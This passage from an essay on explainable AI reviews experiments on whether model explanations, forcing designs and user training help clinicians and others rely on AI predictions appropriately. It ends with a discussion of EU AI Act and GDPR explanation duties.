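Other studies include wrong outputs but present the prediction and the explanation together. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians each assessed ten lung-cancer patients and estimated whether the disease would come under control. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65% after they saw a model's predictions with SHAP explanations. No group saw the predictions without SHAP, so we can't tell how much of the improvement, if any, came from the explanations.

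Explanations usually add little when researchers introduce them as a separate step. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

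*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design and also measured trust and reliance at each step. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of a foetus from ultrasound images of its head. They assessed 65 images unaided, repeated the task with a model's estimates, and then repeated it with explanations as well, waiting at least a day between rounds. Each explanation matched parts of the image to parts of training images, for example to show that the foetus looked like a 30-week foetus in the training data.

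One of the measures of reliance was the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 20 weeks, the model's estimate is 24 and she changes her answer to 23, the weight is (20 − 23) / (20 − 24) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, and 1 means she adopted its estimate. Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, which they defined as moving towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, and not doing so when it wasn't.

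| | Alone | With model's estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |

None of the differences between the last two columns was statistically significant. With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Any apparent benefit could also have come from practice, because everybody saw the explanations last, after doing the task twice.

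The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the average clinician would have done better to copy it. With explanations, underreliance was more common than overreliance, and clinicians lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, although overreliance gets most of the attention in this field. Their underreliance is partly understandable, since sonographers normally measure the head instead of judging its age by eye, and none of them had used heat maps for image analysis before.

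The averages also hide large differences between participants. Four of the ten did worse with explanations than with the model's estimates alone. For one of them, error grew by 4.4 days and agreement with the model fell from 97% to 69%. This participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Another participant's error shrank by 7.1 days, and they said the explanations had improved their trust and understanding. But their agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, so they could have improved by accepting nearly all of its estimates.

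Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved. But age, experience and prior attitudes to AI did not predict who they would be, so a hospital could not have picked them out beforehand. One participant who did slightly worse summed up Rozario and Čevora's case for validation, saying that if an algorithm had proved accurate, "this is as much explanation as I need".

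The measure of appropriate reliance has a weakness, because it depends on whether the person or the AI turned out to be closer to the truth. Fok and Weld give the example of two loan applicants with identical details, one of whom later defaults. If the AI gives the same advice about both, a bank that follows it has relied "appropriately" in one case and "inappropriately" in the other, although it could not have told them apart. They prefer to ask whether the person relied on whichever of the two, herself or the AI, was more likely to be right given what she knew. By that standard, a sonographer who ignored the model and happened to guess well still made a poor decision.

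### Teams of people and AI

The pattern in these medical studies is common. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

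*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis by the same group, gives more recent figures. Across 1,955 results, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations, so the gap has not closed. However, results vary so much between experiments that some teams must do far better than the average.

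Neither average isolates the effect of explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues note that research on human-AI collaboration has focused on systems that suggest decisions and provide confidence levels or explanations. If these regularly helped people catch the AI's mistakes, we would expect teams to beat the AI more often than they do.

### Skipped, misapplied and persuasive explanations

The physicians and pharmacists whom Naiseh and colleagues interviewed often skipped explanations, and some of those who read them misunderstood them. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in a study of chemotherapy prescriptions by Naiseh's team, practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but were no better at identifying the incorrect ones.

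In his doctoral thesis *C-XAI*, Naiseh (2021) argues that researchers had often assumed users would think about an explanation and adjust their trust accordingly. He calls any interface feature that may prevent them from doing so a "trust calibration risk".

Reading an explanation may not help people much in judging whether an output is right. Fok and Weld point out that if the explanation agrees with what a person already thinks, she may become more confident without having learned whether she is right. If it disagrees, she may find it easier to explain the difference away than to change her mind.

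A convincing explanation can also lead people to accept a wrong answer, which is called the "white box paradox". *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* gives some idea of how readily clinicians agree with predictions. Ten clinicians each judged ten real COVID-19 cases, shown with a prediction of whether the patient needed a hospital bed and three kinds of explanation, including SHAP. They knew that some predictions were wrong, but not that half of them were. On average, they agreed with 86% of the predictions. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they also accepted 72% of the wrong ones.

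This evidence for the paradox is weaker than it looks. No group judged the same cases without explanations, so the clinicians might have agreed just as often if they had seen the predictions alone. Each clinician saw the correct predictions first, which gave the system a good record before it made mistakes. A prediction also counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, even though a reasonable colleague might have decided differently. Nicolson and colleagues cite a more direct case, in which explanations of incorrect predictions worsened clinicians' choice of antidepressants.

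Even a faithful explanation can mislead people, so unfaithful explanation methods don't fully account for the paradox. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that classifies a film review as positive and accurately highlights the phrases that influenced it, which praise the special effects and the theme. But the review ends by calling the film terrible. A reader who looks only at the highlighted phrases will agree with the AI. To discover the mistake, they would have to read the whole review, which the AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

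### When an explanation makes checking cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that so many experiments find no benefit from explanations because checking an output still takes too much effort. In their view, people weigh that effort against the risk of being wrong. If checking with the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task alone, as when someone has to read a whole review to check how it was classified, many people will just accept the output. An explanation should reduce overreliance only when it makes checking much easier.

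Five studies with 731 people tested whether explanations help people tell right AI outputs from wrong ones. Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In a pilot study, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time, so neither always following the AI nor always ignoring it was clearly the better strategy. The explanation was a line through the maze to the exit the AI suggested. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

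The first three studies changed the difficulty of the maze and the form of the explanation:

- **Difficulty:** The line made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, where finding the way alone is laborious, it reduced overreliance and also improved accuracy.
- **Written directions:** Some participants got the same route in words, such as "left, up, right". This explanation contained the same information but was tedious to follow, and overreliance was no lower than with no explanation.
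- **Obvious errors:** When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, participants never accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate may be somewhat above zero.

In a fourth study, participants relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer paid 50 cents instead of one cent. This supports the idea that overreliance is partly a choice. A radiologist has far more at stake, but she also has other patients waiting, which limits the time she can spend checking each output.

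The maze experiments matter for the double black-box problem because participants didn't need to trust the explanation method. If a line reaches an exit without crossing a wall, that exit is correct, whether the AI found it that way or a separate program drew the line afterwards. Fok and Weld therefore argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets the person verify the answer. Faithfulness still matters to someone who wants to predict how the AI will behave on the next case.

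They support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier research. In 21, the explanations did not let people verify the AI's answer, and the team did not achieve complementary performance, which means doing better than either the person or the AI alone. In three more, the team achieved it, but people did as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five, which included mazes and trivia questions, people could verify the answer and the team achieved complementary performance.

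This perfect match is somewhat suspect, because Fok and Weld had to use their judgement to decide whether each explanation permitted verification, and the studies already had results. The five successes also involve tasks with a definite answer, and explanations might work better on such tasks for other reasons. But Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how much effort checking took within one task and got the predicted result, which makes the theory more credible than the table alone does.

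If the theory is right, making the model readable doesn't help people tell right outputs from wrong ones either. Fok and Weld cite two studies in which people made no better decisions with inherently interpretable models than with post hoc explanations. Rudin's reasons for preferring readable models, such as letting a defendant contest a rule, don't depend on whether the models help a user spot errors in individual outputs. But even a faithful list of the factors behind a prediction of reoffending doesn't let a judge check whether the defendant will reoffend, because the outcome isn't known yet.

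Medicine falls in between. The annotations on Gaube and colleagues' X-rays showed physicians where to look, and a physician who looked could often see the condition. The psychologists in the previous section could check the patient's answer about his phobia once the model had highlighted it. In both cases the explanation pointed to evidence that exists independently of the model. A red patch does this only if a tumour is visible there. If the software reports no cancer, a patch can't help, because the radiologist would have to examine the entire gland to confirm it. Mazes have a similar asymmetry, since a line that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way out.

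A change to the question can also make an explanation useless. If a maze has three exits and the participant must say which is nearest, a line to one exit no longer lets them check the answer, because another might be closer. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit only if the AI drew the shortest route to each exit. They have not tested this, but it suggests that a doctor choosing between three diagnoses needs to see the evidence for each, and a heat map for the AI's chosen diagnosis covers only one.

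An explanation can also help by exposing an obvious blunder, such as a lung-cancer diagnosis based on something outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this rarely improves decisions, because many wrong answers have plausible reasons and an answer with a bad reason may still be right. Even a doctor who correctly rejects the output must then make the diagnosis from scratch. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues suggests that clinicians may not react to the blunder at all.

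### Deciding before seeing the advice

An interface can prompt people to think about explanations when they don't do so on their own. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs that they call cognitive forcing functions. One made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation, then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

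Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photograph of a meal, then choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. For comparison, some participants had no AI, and others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The table gives the results for identifying the ingredient.

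| | No AI | Shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by a quarter. But people with no AI were right on nearly half of the meals that the AI got wrong, so even with a forcing design, bad advice led people to wrong answers on many meals that they could have got right by themselves.

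Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the forcing designs must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. A quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so the averages imply that people were right on about 72% of the other meals when they saw the suggestion at once, and on about 67% with the forcing designs. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise describe the result as less reliance on both wrong and right suggestions. The designs did not clearly help people tell the two apart, and nobody reached the 75% accuracy that the AI achieved alone. Relying less on the AI could still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong output does more harm than rejecting a right one.

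People found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its interface by asking customers which one they trusted would therefore tend to choose one that lets more errors through.

The benefit was also uneven when Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys hard thinking. Overreliance fell from 77% to 57% among high scorers and from 50% to 37% among the rest, though the second drop was not statistically significant. High scorers had relied more on wrong suggestions to begin with, apparently because the others made more mistakes of their own. High scorers also trusted the forcing designs less than the immediate explanations.

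The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't particularly support making people answer first. The lung-cancer physicians and Nicolson and colleagues' sonographers also made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, but neither study had a group that saw the advice straight away, so they can't show whether the order mattered. Changing a meal plan is also a low-stakes task. A radiologist who had to give her own judgment on every scan before seeing the software's score would lose some of the time the software was meant to save.

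Fok and Weld describe systems that make no recommendation. They present evidence for and against several options and let users choose. Users then have no single answer to accept without thinking, but they have more to read, and the quality of the evidence depends on the method used to select it.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the forcing designs only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision, for example when the AI's confidence is low. This would reduce the burden on users, but it can miss errors that a biased model makes with high confidence. Telling people that the AI's confidence is low may not help much on its own. One version of the immediate design did this, and people performed no better than with the explanation alone.

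## Does training users in AI and in explanation methods help?

Making people answer before they see an AI system's suggestion changes how often they follow it, but it doesn't teach them what a heat map means. Haas and colleagues called for such teaching after interviewing heart specialists, and since 2025 the EU has required organisations to promote AI literacy among their staff. Experiments so far give training only modest support, as some kinds of instruction have helped some people and others have made no detectable difference.

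Even excellent training would solve only half of the double black-box problem. It could help users judge an explanation method, but it cannot make the method faithful to the model. A heat map that misrepresents the prostate network will still misrepresent it no matter how much the radiologist learns about heat maps.

People also use the word "training" for quite different things, which would teach her different lessons.

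| Kind of training | What the radiologist could learn | What she still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| General AI literacy | A network can be right for a bad reason, and a heat map comes from a separate calculation | What this particular heat map shows |
| Instruction in one explanation method | What the map shows, what it leaves out and which settings affect it | Whether the map is faithful to this network |
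| Practice with feedback on errors | On which kinds of scan the software tends to be wrong | Why it gave a particular scan its score |

An instructor could fill the gap in the middle row only if someone had already tested the method on prostate scans, so the research on a method limits how good instruction in it can be.

### General AI literacy

A course can raise people's AI literacy scores without improving the skill they need. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who learned about language models by role-playing how one is trained averaged 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, compared with 51.4 in the control group. The largest gains were on the items about data and about programming AI. The trained group scored 5.53 on recognising when an AI is trying to persuade them, and the control group scored 5.42, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A hospital that evaluated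 its course with a literacy score might therefore learn little about whether its radiologists could judge a heat map.

Kalff and Simbeck, in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, examined whether people with more AI literacy get more out of explanations. They recruited 410 human-resources managers in Germany, who rated their own literacy on 15 statements, such as being able to explain in general how machine learning works. Everyone first saw a dashboard, modelled on a commercial product, that ranked job applicants without saying why. They then saw one of three versions with explanations:

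- the features that mattered most for each applicant, such as expected salary;
- counterfactuals, for example that an applicant would rank lower if she asked for more than €49,000;
- the criteria that the model applied to everybody, such as more than five years' experience.

The managers rated each dashboard on trustworthiness, usefulness and similar qualities. All three kinds of explanation raised these ratings by 0.2 to 0.3 points on average. The increases were statistically significant only among managers with medium or high literacy, so Kalff and Simbeck conclude that explanations need a reader with some prior knowledge. This conclusion is shaky because only 91 managers had low literacy, spread over three versions of the dashboard. Their ratings rose by about 0.2 to 0.3 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in the other groups, and a larger study might have found a statistically significant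 increase for them too.

The managers also judged five statements about what each dashboard showed, answering "yes", "no" or "you can't tell". The table gives the average number of correct answers before and after the explanations appeared. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Explanation | Low literacy | Medium literacy | High literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
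| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Model criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Guessing at random would yield about 1.7 correct answers, so most of these scores are poor. The model criteria lowered every group's scores, including those of the managers who thought they knew the most about AI. These managers preferred the dashboard with the criteria.

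The one large improvement came from high-literacy managers who saw the important features, and Kalff and Simbeck are rightly puzzled by it. This group had the lowest starting score of the nine groups, although everyone had seen the same first dashboard. A score that is low by bad luck tends to rise on a second test, which probably explains part of the gain. Luck can't easily explain the whole gain, because the group also finished with the highest score in the table.

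High-literacy managers started with fewer correct answers than low-literacy managers in all three rows. Kalff and Simbeck suspect that the managers' self-ratings may have measured confidence as much as knowledge. The managers received no training in the study, so it cannot show what a course would have achieved.

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) checked participants' knowledge more carefully. They compared 96 students on a university AI course, who had all passed a screening test, with 83 people recruited online who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in English, another announced each move ("I will move right"), and the third displayed a row of unlabelled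 numbers.

The numbers were Q-values, the algorithm's estimates of the future reward from each possible action. The robot takes the action with the highest value. Someone who knew this could work out the next move from the numbers, but not why the algorithm rated that move highest.

The students rated the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, even though they found it harder to understand. Across all the questions, their odds of ranking it higher were about twice those of the people without an AI background. Many thought the numbers would help them debug the robot, although they did not know what the numbers meant. The other group also read too much into the numbers, but for a different reason. One participant in that group considered the robot intelligent because its output was incomprehensible.

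The students had some reason to trust the numbers. Their course had covered this kind of algorithm, and a few correctly worked out that the robot was choosing the action with the highest value. Most did not, but many still gave the robot credit for its mathematics.

The students ranked the robot that gave reasons first on all five questions, including how intelligent and how understandable it was. A translation network produced those reasons. It was designed to sound plausible, like a person thinking aloud while doing the task, and nothing ensured that the reasons matched the algorithm's calculations. The two groups did not differ significantly in how highly they ranked this robot, so taking an AI course had apparently not made students warier of it.

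That doesn't prove that the students believed the reasons. They had to rank three robots, and only one of them gave reasons. They also never had to use the explanations to make a decision, and university students differ from online workers in more than their knowledge of AI. Still, the result fits Krishna and colleagues' finding that people with technical training often chose between conflicting explanations by intuition.

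### Instruction about a particular system

Comparing existing groups can't separate the effect of knowledge from other differences between them. Leichtmann and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on Trust and Human Behavior*, avoided this problem by assigning instruction at random. About 400 people went on a virtual mushroom hunt with an app that classified photographs. They had to pick the edible mushrooms and leave the poisonous ones. Participants received explanations of the app's classifications, extra information about how the AI worked, both, or neither.

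The explanations helped people make better decisions and calibrate their trust better. The extra information had no detectable effect on performance, and people who knew more about AI or mushrooms did no better.

This result is more favourable to explanations than most of those in the previous section. The explanations included pictures of similar mushrooms as well as highlighted regions, so participants had something to compare the photograph with. That fits the theory that explanations help when they make an output easier to check, although the experiment did not test the pictures separately from the highlights. It is also understandable that the instruction failed, because someone who learns how a network processes images still does not know which mushrooms this particular network confuses.

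Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, ran a randomised experiment comparing interactive and non-interactive tutorials, some of which covered the specific model that people were about to use. An interactive tutorial on the specific model reduced overreliance among people who were good at the task, in cases where they could do better than the model. Tutorials had no effect on how much weaker performers relied on the model.

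A warning that a model can fail is more useful to people who already have a good answer of their own. If this finding carries over to medicine, a radiologist would benefit more from a tutorial on her software than a patient would from one on an app used at home. The finding also suggests that hospitals should prefer a short lesson on the software they have bought to a general course on AI.

Both experiments taught people about models. A lesson on explanation methods would cover different material, much of it easy to demonstrate. An instructor could show radiologists the maps that Guided BackProp produces for a trained network and for a scrambled one, and ask them to tell which is which. She could show loan officers two correct SHAP charts for the same applicant. To measure the benefit, researchers could repeat the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, in which readers drew conclusions that the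 explanations did not support, and give half the participants such a lesson first.

### Telling people about a model's limits

Users may not need a lesson on machine learning if someone tells them where the system is weak. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people selected to be representative of the UK population. They preregistered the study by publishing their hypotheses and plans beforehand, which makes it harder to search the data for a favorable result.

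Each participant assessed an AI system's predictions for 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, they saw the image, a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map. The reliability score indicated how similar the image was to the model's training data. The heat map came from Integrated Gradients, the method with mixed results on randomised networks. Participants then rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, each from 0 to 100. Those who estimated the accuracy best could earn a bonus of £1.50.

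Before the participants began, the researchers randomly assigned each of them one of five introductions to the system. The table shows how much each group then trusted the predictions, measured as the average of the trust and trustworthiness ratings.

| Introduction | Average trust |
|---|---|
| No examples | 67 |
| Two confident predictions | 70 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 71 |
| One confident and one unconfident prediction | 71 |
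| One of each, plus a warning about the model's limits | 73 |

According to the warning, slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction and the heat map, even though the lesion was the same. The group that received the warning trusted the predictions most, even though this is a serious defect. Its average trust was six points above that of the group with no examples, and its estimates of accuracy were also about six points higher.

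The six-point difference between the warned group and the lowest group may have little to do with the warning, because the warned group had also seen two examples that the lowest group had not. The fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same kind of examples without the warning, and that difference was only two points and not statistically significant. People may trust a system more when its makers are open about its faults, but this comparison doesn't show it.

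More trust can be good if the system is accurate enough to deserve it. A rise in trust from 67 to 73 brings a person closer to the model's actual accuracy if the model is right on 80% of the lesions she sees, but further from it if the model is right on only 60%. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and six benchmarks, including the model's accuracy on the lesions each person saw. After allowing for differences between participants, they found that the warned group and the group with no examples differed significantly on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy. They conclude that disclosing limits was the only part of the introduction that reliably affected calibration case by case. But they also call the differences inconsistent, and the differences do not establish that the warning made people's trust better calibrated.

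The warned group again scored higher than the group with no examples on a general questionnaire about trust in the system. This difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for how inclined people had been to trust AI before the study.

The choice of lesions seemed to matter far more than the introduction. There were five sets of 15 lesions, and the model did better on some sets than on others. The set explained about 31% of the variation in the distance between trust and the benchmarks, and the introduction about 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed how good the predictions were.

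However, a large share of variation explained by the set could equally mean that participants noticed no difference between the sets. Suppose the model is right on 70% of one set and 90% of another, and everybody rates their trust at 70. The distance between trust and accuracy is then 0 for the first set and 20 for the second, so the set explains all the variation in distance even though nobody responded to it. The trust ratings are a better guide to whether participants responded, and the set explained only 6.4% of the variation in those.

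Trust fell slightly over the 15 lesions, but the decline was no longer significant once the analysis included the introductions. Ventura and colleagues found no sign that calibration improved with experience, but they could not reliably estimate how it changed from one lesion to the next, so experience may still help. Participants also barely distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, which suggests that many of them gave the same overall impression in all three ratings. Their scores on a five-question AI knowledge test did not predict their trust, but the test was rather unreliable.

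### Practice with feedback

Nobody told the participants in the skin-lesion study which predictions were right, so they could learn little from the experience. A hospital could have its radiologists practice on old scans with known biopsy results. For each scan, the radiologist would see the score and heat map, decide whether to follow the software, and then learn the biopsy result.

Rare errors make this harder. Suppose the software is wrong on 10% of scans, and a tenth of those errors occur because the network relied on a stray mark. A radiologist who practises on 50 ordinary scans will see about five errors, but she has only about a 39% chance of seeing at least one caused by a stray mark. The hospital could add more errors to the practice set, but she might then think the software is worse than it is and ignore good advice. Ignoring good advice did more damage than overreliance among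 the clinicians in Nicolson and colleagues' study. The hospital would therefore also have to tell her the real error rate.

Biopsies also give her feedback only on the score. To practise judging heat maps, she would need scans from networks with planted marks, so that an instructor could tell her which maps showed the true reason. She might discover that she can't tell a faithful map from a misleading one by looking, which would be a reason to stop relying on the maps.

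There is little direct evidence on whether training helps professionals. None of the experiments above trained clinicians, and the HR managers received no instruction. The clinicians in Nicolson and colleagues' study were new to heat maps and might have gained more from the explanations after some training. But *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on human-AI decisions, found mixed results for attempts to improve people's reliance on AI, and several attempts had no effect or a negative one.

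### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains duties on AI literacy, oversight and explanation. Under the Act, a provider is an organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and a deployer is one that uses the system in its work. The strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medicine. The table summarises four of the Act's articles as originally adopted.

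| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure, as far as possible, that staff who work with AI systems have sufficient AI literacy |
| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limits |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to overreliance and override it |
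| 86 | Deployers of certain high-risk systems | Give people who are seriously affected by a decision a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in it |

Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025. In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus package of amendments, the European Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy. Organisations can find their present duty in the amended act, but neither the 2024 wording nor the Commission's proposal requires anyone to show that trained staff can tell right outputs from wrong ones.

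The Omnibus also delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved those duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists individually, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. As of October 2026, articles 13 and 14 therefore do not yet bind the makers of the radiologist's software. Article 86 is in a different part of the act but covers only high-risk systems, so it is less clear whether people can use it before the high-risk rules apply.

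Once article 13 applies, it will require providers to tell hospitals how accurate a system is. This should help doctors more than a general course would, because it concerns the software they use. But neither article 13 nor article 14 expressly requires a provider to test whether a heat map matches the model. Article 14 says that the people overseeing a system should be able to interpret its output correctly with the interpretation tools available, which assumes that the tools are sound.

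Article 86 will help loan applicants and rejected job candidates more than radiology patients. It covers the uses that the act lists individually, whereas diagnostic software generally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device.

The loan applicant already has some protection under the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result.

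The court added that the explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a list of every step in the calculation would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

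The ruling partly answers Rudin's question about whether a legally required explanation has to be accurate, because an explanation that described principles the company had not applied would fail the court's standard. The company could follow the court's suggestion about different data without LIME or SHAP by querying the model repeatedly, as in the earlier list of incomes and scores, but it would choose which changes to try.

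The applicant still has no easy way to check what she is told. The company holds the model, and she sees only its letter.

### Who should bear the burden

A company could therefore comply on paper with explanations that nobody has tested. A bank might send a rejected applicant a list of factors from a SHAP chart, and its staff might all hold certificates from an AI literacy course, but neither would show that the list accurately described how the model reached its decision. Regulators could reduce this risk by asking providers for the results of planted-cause tests when they check whether a system's output can be interpreted correctly. Article 13 seems to allow such a request but does not clearly require it.

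Training can also shift work and blame from those best placed to test an explanation method to those worst placed. A vendor can test its heat maps once on behalf of all the hospitals that buy the software. If it doesn't, each hospital must teach each radiologist to be suspicious of them, and teach her again when an update changes the method or its settings. After a mistake, the hospital can point out that she took a course on overreliance. The course then protects the hospital much as a heat map in the patient's file protects a doctor who follows the score.

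It is fair to expect users to learn something about the tools they use, just as doctors have to learn the side effects of the drugs they prescribe. But doctors can learn those side effects because manufacturers have to run trials before they can sell a drug. If a heat map hasn't been tested, a course can teach a radiologist how the software highlights parts of a scan, but not how often it highlights the right parts.
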